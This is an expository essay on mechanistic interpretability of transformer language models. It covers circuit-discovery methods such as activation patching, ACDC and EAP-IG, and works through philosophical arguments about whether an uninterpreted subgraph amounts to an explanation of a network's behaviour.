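# What counts as an explanation of a neural network: giving meaning to the nodes, edges and intermediate states of a circuit

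## Circuits and how researchers find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of the work is finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the field's name in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The research began with image classifiers and moved to language models in 2021. Most of it now concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

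### The network as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It computes these scores using weights, which are learned in training and stay the same for every input. The intermediate values it computes are called activations, and they depend on the input. The experiments below overwrite activations and leave the weights unchanged.

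At each token position the model carries a vector called the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each position in the text so far, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. The numbers in the longer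 list are the activations of the MLP's neurons. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that many circuit studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term in a sum. This lets researchers draw the model as a computational graph whose nodes are operations, with an edge from each node to every later node that takes in its output.

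A network's graph depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide the network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe coarse graphs with one node per head or MLP, and finer ones with separate nodes for each input to a head, each neuron, or each token position. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

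### Neurons and learned features

A single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated, which makes neurons less natural as nodes for a fine-grained graph than they first appear. The stock example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. A single neuron then contributes to many directions. Anthropic researchers used toy models in the report series Transformer Circuits Thread to show that superposition can arise in ordinary training when the useful properties are sparse in the data, so that few occur together.

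If that is right, the better nodes are the directions themselves, and someone has to find them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in activation space, and this learned unit is called a feature. The training objective doesn't supply labels for the features, so a researcher or, increasingly, another language model labels each one by reading the texts on which it takes high values and looking for what they share.

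A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder attempts to describe that step by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using the same kind of sparse list of features, so researchers can trace a chain of features through the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers.

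However, the nodes now belong to a substitute for the network. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders fully replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers studying a single prompt hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms, which makes the match exact for that prompt.

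Whether neurons needed replacing at all is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons have one main job and that earlier tools had missed it. He thinks the cat faces and car fronts that activate the InceptionV1 neuron share a pointed, V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. By 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. He now says about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, his preliminary estimate is about 90% of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's high and low activations separately.

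These figures are hard to compare, and the blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading them as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same scale. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. So the choice between neurons and learned features as nodes remains open, and current studies use both, along with whole heads and MLPs.

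### The indirect object task

One small task recurs throughout the literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items.

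The score for the task is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the other one. A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and the difference was positive for 99.3% of them, so there is a reliable behaviour to explain. The task remains a standard test case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) runs versions of it on GPT-2 small and on two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

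### One search, step by step

To find which heads in GPT-2 small this behaviour depends on, a researcher needs pairs of inputs as well as the task and the score. Each pair has a clean sentence and a corrupted one with the same grammar but without the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues corrupted their sentences by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, which gives sentences like "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so no single name is the right answer.

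Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the basic experiment as three runs of the model. The researcher runs the clean sentence and saves every activation, then does the same with the corrupted sentence. In the patched run she feeds in the clean sentence again, but overwrites the output of one head with the value it took on the corrupted sentence. Everything downstream recomputes as normal. The effect of the head is

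effect = score(clean run) − score(patched run)

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1, for example, the behaviour depended on something this head passed on. If it stays at 3.5, the head made no difference on this pair, at least with the other heads intact. Averaging over many pairs gives the head's overall effect. Overwriting an activation with its value from a different input is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the right answer.

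Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average activation. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over the three-name sentences, which remove whatever varies with the names and keep what the sentences share. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange interventions, citing an argument that zeros and averages both put the network into states that no real input would produce.

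That argument does not settle which replacement works best in practice. Conmy and colleagues also tested their search algorithm on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The algorithm did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

Patching a whole head shows that the head matters, but not which later components use its output. To find that out, researchers patch an edge, changing what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the heads that directly affect the logits to the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. The parts that remain after the search make up the circuit. Researchers usually test its behavioural faithfulness by ablating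 everything outside it and comparing the outputs with the full model's.

### From ACDC to the methods of 2026

Doing this by hand takes a long time. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search. The algorithm starts from the complete graph and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces each edge's activation with the one from the corrupted input, and measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). If this increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge. It then tests the next edge on the remaining graph.

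Their main example was a task called Greater-Than, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. But the result depends on how ACDC is run. A higher threshold τ tends to give a smaller circuit, and in one experiment the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the result.

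It is also slow, because each edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects with calculus:

effect of an edge ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the score

Two forward runs supply the activations for every edge, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. However, a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a patch can be a large change. EAP-IG addresses this by using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG for large-scale analysis and describes an alternative, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

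In 2026, EAP-IG is close to a default method for finding circuits. Makou and colleagues note that one version of it has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. In the standard workflow for such methods, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers score every edge on every example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally at least 80% of the full model's performance on held-out examples.

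Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to switch off. Another group of methods builds a graph of transcoder features for a single prompt, whereas the methods above usually seek one circuit for a whole task. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes thirteen discovery algorithms. ACDC is still in use; for example, Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits with it.

Most of these methods still rely on paired inputs, which are easy to write for template sentences about Mary and John. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such pairs are much harder to construct for natural text or for behaviour that unfolds over several steps. This partly explains why researchers keep using the same few toy tasks.

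### Where and what

Every procedure so far ends with a list of nodes and edges. The list identifies the parts of the network that the behaviour depends on, but not what those parts do. Conmy and colleagues explicitly leave that question for later, when researchers have the subgraph and can form and test hypotheses about the function of each node. ACDC does not output descriptions like those in the original manual study of Greater-Than, which identified early components that respond to the "17" and later ones that raise the logits of larger numbers.

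Makou and colleagues draw the manual and automated routes side by side. In the manual route, researchers locate the components, interpret each one's role, and then evaluate the result. The automated route goes from the full graph to scores, a selection and an evaluation, with no interpreting step. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also divide the work into two stages, identifying a minimal part of the graph and then interpreting it. They observe that researchers can pose the search for the subgraph as a well-defined optimisation problem, while interpreting it still takes a lot of manual effort.

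Researchers use the word "circuit" both for a subgraph found by a search and for one that has also been interpreted. Sun and Toneva use it in the first sense, as does *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which defines a circuit as a subgraph of components "hypothesized to drive the model's behavior on a task" and doesn't mention meaning. In 2022, Wang and colleagues set out to find a subgraph that was both responsible for the task and human-understandable. Rai and colleagues introduce circuit discovery as "localizing and interpreting a circuit", but their formal definition counts a circuit as a faithful mechanistic explanation whenever the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else, which can be true before anyone has interpreted the subgraph. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, classes circuit discovery as a localising method but also credits it with "mechanistically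 structured explanations".

It helps to keep "circuit" for the subgraph and "interpretation" for the statement of what its nodes, edges and intermediate states stand for or do. When someone claims to have found the circuit for a task, readers therefore have to check whether the claim includes an interpretation or only a subgraph. Wang and colleagues supplied both for the indirect object task. They identified a set of 26 attention heads and explained what each group of heads does. An ACDC run on the same task returns heads and edges but doesn't explain what they do.

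## Why a subgraph alone may not explain

A list of heads and edges tells a researcher where to look. Critics doubt that it explains anything on its own, and their argument is short:

1. An explanation shows how a behaviour comes about, and so lets people work out what would happen if things were different.
2. A subgraph with uninterpreted parts shows only which parts matter, for the inputs a researcher tried and the ablation she used.
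3. So a subgraph with uninterpreted parts is not yet an explanation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers have used interventions to show that a component is causally relevant without finding out what it computes. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 draws on a long debate in the philosophy of science. Premise 2 needs more defense than it seems to.

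### What an explanation has to do

A barometer lets people predict sunny weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The philosopher Woodward's (1997) account of explanation captures this difference. On his view, an explanation must show both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions, so that people can use the explanation to answer "what if things had been different" questions.

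Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that deeper explanations answer more of these questions, and that in many sciences they do so by describing a mechanism: the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. His main case is a model that predicts very well and, in his view, doesn't explain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell:

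I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, the total current I across the cell's membrane is the sum of a charging current, a potassium current, a sodium current and a small leak. Most of the symbols stand for electrical quantities such as the voltage V. But n, m and h are variables that change with voltage and time, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose them because they fitted the recorded curves. They suggested that m³h could be the probability that three "activation" molecules have moved into place and no "inactivation" molecule is in the way. But they wrote that the equations' success was no evidence for this interpretation, because very different equations would probably have predicted the data just as well. According to Craver, the explanation came later, when biochemists isolated the protein channels that open and close to let the ions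 through.

Craver rates models on two scales. One runs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description. Scientists can hide these gaps, even from themselves, with filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name an activity they can't yet describe. The other scale runs from how-possibly models, which describe some mechanism that would produce the behaviour, to how-actually models, which describe the mechanism that does. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but they aren't a how-actually model of human multiplication, because most people don't multiply that way.

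Both scales apply to labelled circuits as well as bare ones. Barez and colleagues point out that calling a feature a "borzoi detector", or a head a "previous-token copier", may reflect a subjective human choice. Such a label could be a filler term or a how-possibly story, so labelling the nodes doesn't automatically turn a subgraph into an explanation. The critics argue only that a subgraph can't be an explanation without an account of what its parts do.

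In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Daniel Weiskopf (2011) argues that explanations don't have to describe mechanisms, and that non-mechanistic models of capacities such as object recognition can meet the same standards as mechanistic ones. Such a model can describe how a capacity works without tying every step to a physical part. A bare subgraph has the parts but doesn't describe the steps, so his argument gives little support for counting it as an explanation.

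The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis also show this gap. The computational level describes what a system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level describes how the machinery carries out that procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where researchers already know essentially everything. For the sentences about Mary and John, a computational account might be that the model works out who receives the drink. An algorithmic account might be that it detects which name occurs twice and copies the other one. An uninterpreted subgraph supplies neither account, because it is just a shorter list of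 matrix multiplications than the full network's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, and conclude that explanations are the particular kind of compression that helps people understand. For example, someone who has a pendulum's equation and its starting conditions can throw away the record of its positions, because the equation reproduces them. A zip file is also shorter than its contents, but it doesn't help anyone understand them. ACDC kept 68 edges for the Greater-Than task, and that number alone doesn't show whether they are more like the equation or the zip file.

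### The whole network as its own circuit

The problem with premise 2 is that a subgraph comes with its weights, so researchers can run it to answer many what-if questions.

If a search removes nothing, the resulting subgraph is the whole network, and its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. It also does very well on a literal reading of Woodward's test, because we can change the input or any activation, run the network and see what happens. Yet nobody regards a copy of a network as an explanation of it. If it were one, interpretability research would have been unnecessary from the start. So premise 1 must require more than a way to find out what would happen under such changes.

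In their two-part paper *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) spell out what the extra requirement could be. They want an explanatory model both to describe the causal relationships in the target system and to be intelligible, in the sense that people can mentally manipulate it. Their causal requirement builds on David Kaplan and Craver's rule that the variables in the model must correspond to real components, activities or organisational features of the system, and that the dependencies among the variables must correspond to real causal relations.

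Brain models struggle to meet that rule. A subgraph of a neural network meets most of it automatically, since its nodes and edges are the network's own parts and connections. But it fails on intelligibility, because a researcher who has just run ACDC has the parts but lacks a compact equation like the one Hodgkin and Huxley wrote without knowing the parts.

ACDC removed about 99.8% of the edges for Greater-Than. Nobody could tell from the full graph which edges the behaviour needed, but after the search a researcher can predict, without running anything, that cutting one of the discarded edges shouldn't matter much. This prediction is limited to the inputs and the way of replacing activations used in the search. It is still information about what depends on what, which is the sort of thing Woodward asks for.

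For the edges that remain, though, the researcher knows no more than she did before. She has the weights and the activations on any input she runs. Removing the other edges leaves her less to interpret, which can help a great deal in practice. If three nodes are left, she may see at a glance what they compute, but she is then interpreting the subgraph, and its small size has only made that easier.

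A toy example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that a circuit being small isn't always enough to explain what it does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The top and bottom halves take the same eight true-or-false inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

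The diagram fits on a page, and everyone knows what each gate does. A reader can trace any of the 256 cases by hand and still not know why the answer is always TRUE. Patching wouldn't help her either. For each of the 14 gates before the final OR, replacing its value with the one it takes on a different input flips the output to FALSE in some cases. All 14 are therefore causally relevant, and the final OR produces the output, so the "circuit" for the behaviour is the whole diagram.

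The explanation is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. The NOT gates are arranged so that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top. The output is therefore always TRUE, because "something or its opposite" is always true. A reader who sees this can answer new questions without tracing the circuit. For example, if she swaps an AND for an OR in the top half and makes the reverse swap in the bottom half, the output will still always be TRUE, but if she changes only one half, that is no longer guaranteed.

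She was missing a relation between the halves, which no amount of deleting would have given her. So the critics seem to be right on the question of kind or amount. Removing most of a network adds facts about relevance and shrinks the remaining problem, but what the remaining parts do together is a further fact that someone has to find. The weak point is the word "only" in premise 2, because researchers who can run a subgraph can learn many facts from it besides which parts matter, although the subgraph doesn't organise those facts.

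### Matching the intermediate steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. They call this the ur-explanation and think an interpretation should be accurate about it. Since researchers are trying to extract the ur-explanation, an explanation that gets all the outputs right can still be wrong if it misdescribes those computations.

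This leads them to separate two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation and the network to produce the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. They define an explanation E as explanatorily faithful to a model M, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ given by E at each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ. For example, if someone explained a network's multiplication as repeated addition when it really works by adding logarithms, the outputs could agree on every test but the intermediate values wouldn't.

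This standard is useful for ruling out how-possibly stories, but it doesn't establish the critics' point that a subgraph alone may not explain. The whole network matches its own intermediate activations exactly, so under the definition it is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, and a good subgraph may come close. Explanatory faithfulness measures whether an explanation is accurate, but we need a separate test of whether something is an explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide part of such a test in their remarks on compression. They also require that explanations in this field concern the model itself (and not a larger system built around it), refer to real entities, trace a causal chain without gaps from start to finish, and be falsifiable. But they describe these as necessary conditions, and leave the question of what makes one explanation better than another for future work.

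Checking whether an explanation matches a network also requires a rule for translating between them. For example, a step in the explanation may have "John" as the repeated name, where the network has a long vector of numbers. Theories of causal abstraction aim to define which translations are legitimate. Researchers must also choose how close the match should be, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They endorse a saying they call Dmitry's Koan, that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

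### Localisation as part of an explanation

One natural reply to the critics is that they are asking for a complete explanation when a partial one may be available. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that explanation is typically not all-or-nothing, and that it is better to ask how much explanatory information a model conveys. They are discussing deep networks as models of the brain, but the same advice applies to circuits. Someone's fondness for ultra-processed food partly explains why they weigh what they do. Similarly, knowing which 26 heads GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name could partly explain how it picks the name.

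This seems right, and the critics should probably soften their conclusion from "not an explanation" to "a small part of one". Craver allows that a sketch explains partially. He credits Hodgkin and Huxley with one because they knew that ions flow through the membrane and that this flow makes up the current. But their sketch included some activities as well as parts, while an uninterpreted subgraph leaves every activity blank.

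The word "localisation" makes the reply sound stronger than it is. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how philosophers of science use the term. Scientists first decompose a task into simpler operations, then localise each operation by linking it to a part that performs it. Sometimes they also recompose, building a model from what they have learned to see how the parts produce the whole. A search like ACDC does less than localisation in this sense, because it assigns no operations.

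Rabiza's example of the full procedure is work from 2021 by Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, on neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They labelled the neurons in the first five convolutional layers, grouped them into families, and traced how the weights connected one family to the next. From this they inferred a short algorithm in which simple edge filters build up into lines, and lines into curves. They then implemented the algorithm in a new network from scratch. The procedure included both a subgraph and an account of what each family contributes.

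If a subgraph is one part of an explanation, one would like to know what the other parts are. Hu and colleagues offer a list, drawn from the history of neuroscience. Their framework starts from the point that every inference depends on how researchers measured. It then asks five things of them:

- to treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, head, circuit) as a hypothesis;
- to separate information that is present in the network from information the network uses;
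- to separate a component's causal relevance from its causal role;
- to separate the roles of individual components from the way those roles are organised;
- to check what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs, and then go back and revise the choice of unit.

A circuit search mostly shows which components are causally relevant to a behavior. Inferring their causal roles from this is harder than it sounds, as Hu and colleagues show with a case from songbirds. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain impairs its singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their singing. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect was poor evidence that the region itself produces song.

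Language models have a version of the same problem. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by different amounts on different inputs. The measured effect therefore reflects both the head and how the rest of the network responds to its removal. To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and deriving predictions that don't follow from rival accounts. For instance, if a head detects the repeated name, changing what it detects should shift particular downstream quantities in a particular direction and leave others roughly unchanged.

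Knowing what each component does still doesn't show how the components work together. In mice that are about to make a movement, a planning area in each half of the brain is active beforehand. Each side might hold the plan separately, or the two sides might keep each other going. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. The results best fit a third account, in which either side can maintain the plan and restore the other. Recording from each side without silencing either would have shown much the same activity under all three accounts. Similarly, knowing that two attention heads both copy names doesn't show whether the model needs both or whether one is a backup.

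Hu and colleagues don't say how many rival accounts an experiment has to exclude before a role counts as established, and they illustrate their five principles with separate past results rather than applying all five to one circuit. Still, their list shows how much work remains after an automated search stops.

### Prediction and control

A more radical reply is that we don't need to know what the subgraph's parts mean. If we study a network to predict what it will do and to change it when necessary, a subgraph that lets us do both is good enough, and it doesn't matter whether it "really" explains the network.

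Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend something close to this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They reject the idea that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. They are pluralists about which explanation to use, but they don't reduce explanation to prediction and control, because their criteria also include causal understanding.

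Chirimuuta takes the pragmatic view further in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, arguing that the understanding a model provides trades off against its predictive accuracy. If so, a researcher who replaces a messy subgraph with a simple account of detecting and copying names may predict the network's outputs less accurately than someone who just runs the subgraph.

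Craver answers by accepting the pragmatic standard. He argues that models of mechanisms are more useful than mere summaries because they reveal the conditions under which a pattern will break down. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, who had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Three of the seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, which avoided the trap. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless. They had learned a rule that worked but, if Povinelli is right, did not understand why.

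A researcher with a bare subgraph is in a better position than the chimpanzees, since she can run it under new conditions. But the search selected that subgraph using one kind of input. Suppose she wants to know what happens in a sentence where both names occur twice. She can run the subgraph on it, but she has no particular reason to trust the result, because the full network may use components that the search discarded. If she also knows that the model looks for the repeated name and copies the other one, she can see in advance that the model is likely to fail on this sentence, and test it.

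How much interpretation matters depends on the task. A list of components might be enough to switch off one behaviour on a narrow set of inputs. The case for interpretation is stronger when inputs vary in ways that nobody has listed, but it rests on a prediction that interpreted circuits will prove more useful. In a comment on the post *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a member of ARC wrote that mechanistic interpretability had so far done very little to beat simpler baselines on practical tasks. A critic agreed but thought this was the wrong measure, because by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

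### Explanations that people cannot follow

The discussion so far has relied on whether a human reader can understand an explanation. One can object that this standard is too narrow. A correct account of a large network may still be the explanation even if it runs to a billion lines, and our inability to take it in would reflect human limits.

ARC has built a research programme on roughly this idea. It wants explanations that a computer can find and use to check a network's behaviour, without anyone having to read them. The obvious candidate is a mathematical proof, and here ARC follows a study by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs that its accuracy is at least a given figure. Checking every possible input gives the best figure but makes the proof very long, while a one-line proof shows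 only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure establish better figures for their length, which fits mathematicians' intuition that a shorter proof gives more insight.

But ARC doubts that proofs can work for large networks. A proof has to rule out every interaction between the parts, including accidental ones, and proving that there is no hidden pattern is often hopeless. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. People believe it because they know of no pattern in the digits and so treat them as random. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. Someone reasoning this way assumes by default that there is no structure, makes the best estimate given the structure found so far, and revises it if more turns up. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024)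 says that, like proofs, these arguments are formal objects that don't have to be understandable to humans, even if a person could check each step.

To compare such explanations, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The left-hand term counts the free choices in the explanation, and the right-hand term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. In the circuit with 15 gates, without an explanation, the 256 TRUE outputs are as unlikely as 256 fair coin flips all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Since an OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, the total falls to 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits. Adding the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and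 lowers the total only slightly, to about 107.17. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates takes 7 more bits and guarantees that the output is TRUE, so the right-hand term falls to zero and the total is 23 bits.

On this approach, even a lookup table is a good enough explanation if the network has memorised unrelated facts and no other account has a lower total surprise. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses a related worry about language models, which learn both general patterns and brute facts. It suggests that an explanation should treat "Obama follows Barack" as a basic fact only to the extent that the model learned it as one in training.

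Surprise accounting avoids the charge of parochialism because it doesn't refer to human readers. But a bare subgraph still may not count as an explanation under it. In the toy circuit, reporting that the behaviour's circuit is the whole diagram does not lower the total surprise at all. A subgraph of a language model might lower it, because showing that most of the network is irrelevant can leave less to account for. But the subgraph would count as an explanation only if it made the behaviour less surprising, which is not the same as reproducing the behaviour. So premise 1 excludes a mere list of parts even if people need not be able to follow an explanation.

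It is unclear whether anyone can find heuristic explanations for real networks. The critic in the discussion of ARC's research argued that surprise accounting would be a good way to measure an existing interpretation but doesn't show how to find one. In 2026 ARC was still working largely on random networks, and it launched a public contest to improve its estimates of how they behave. Paul Christiano returned that year as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for what networks do is not much harder than training the networks, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

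Cao and Yamins keep the human reader but relax what she has to grasp. Their example of easy intelligibility comes from the early visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. To a fair approximation, one short formula describes them all:

g(x, y; f, θ) ∝ exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · exp(2πi f(x cos θ + y sin θ))

Here x and y are positions in the image, f is the frequency of the edge pattern, and θ is its angle. The formula lets a reader work out what would happen if the brain lost its filters for one angle, without running a simulation. Cao and Yamins see no good reason to expect such a formula for a deep network, or for a brain, because systems that result from long optimisation tend to have complicated forms. A deep network trained to recognise objects predicts these neurons' responses better than the formula does, but it is much harder to think about.

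Cao and Yamins suggest understanding such systems by asking why they came out as they did. If only a few designs can do a task well, the task's demands explain why any system that succeeds has certain features. Networks trained only to categorise photographs, for example, developed internal layers that predict activity in successive areas of the primate visual system. Cao and Yamins take this as a sign that the task strongly constrains the solution. The approach explains less when many different designs would do, since the one a network ends up with is then mostly a historical accident. Even where the approach works, it explains only why a network has certain kinds of parts. A researcher with a particular subgraph still has to find out what each head or feature contributes.

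Most interpretability researchers want more than that. They hope to describe the steps themselves in terms people can follow, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this hope rests on an unproven assumption. A network might use some concepts that humans lack. People may be able to learn many of these, given effort and a good explanation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. If much of a network's computation uses alien concepts, researchers could locate every relevant part and never be able to say what the parts stand for.

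Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the assumption that this isn't so. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, humans can understand most of the important behaviour. They compare the idea to universality in computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other in its class, with notes, tools and patience.

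Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true. They also don't define the complexity class or what it would mean to understand "most" of a model's behaviour, so it isn't yet clear what would prove or refute the principle. Partial successes like the curve detectors show that people can understand some of what networks learn, but they are weak evidence about the rest, because researchers tend to study behaviours they have some hope of understanding. Colaço and colleagues add that what scientists find intelligible changes over time, and that an idea that baffles one generation can become fundamental to the science of the next. A concept that looks alien now may only be unfamiliar, and nobody yet has a test to tell which it is.

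## What it shows when a subgraph reproduces behaviour

If a behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside a subgraph, the subgraph is enough to produce that behaviour, at least on the inputs they tried and with the replacement values they chose. This doesn't show that the full network produces the behaviour in the same way, because the subgraph runs under conditions that never occur in the full network, and a search can find a subgraph that depends on those conditions.

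### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three checks in their study of the indirect object task, and much of the later work uses some version of them. We can see how the checks differ in a made-up model with two attention heads, A and B, that both copy the right name. The model's average score F is 4 if at least one head is working and 0 if neither is.

To compare behavioural faithfulness across tasks, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put it on a common scale:

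faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean inputs, and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted inputs. A circuit with only head A scores 4, the same as the full model on clean inputs. If b′ is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1, which is perfect. For comparison, the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference.

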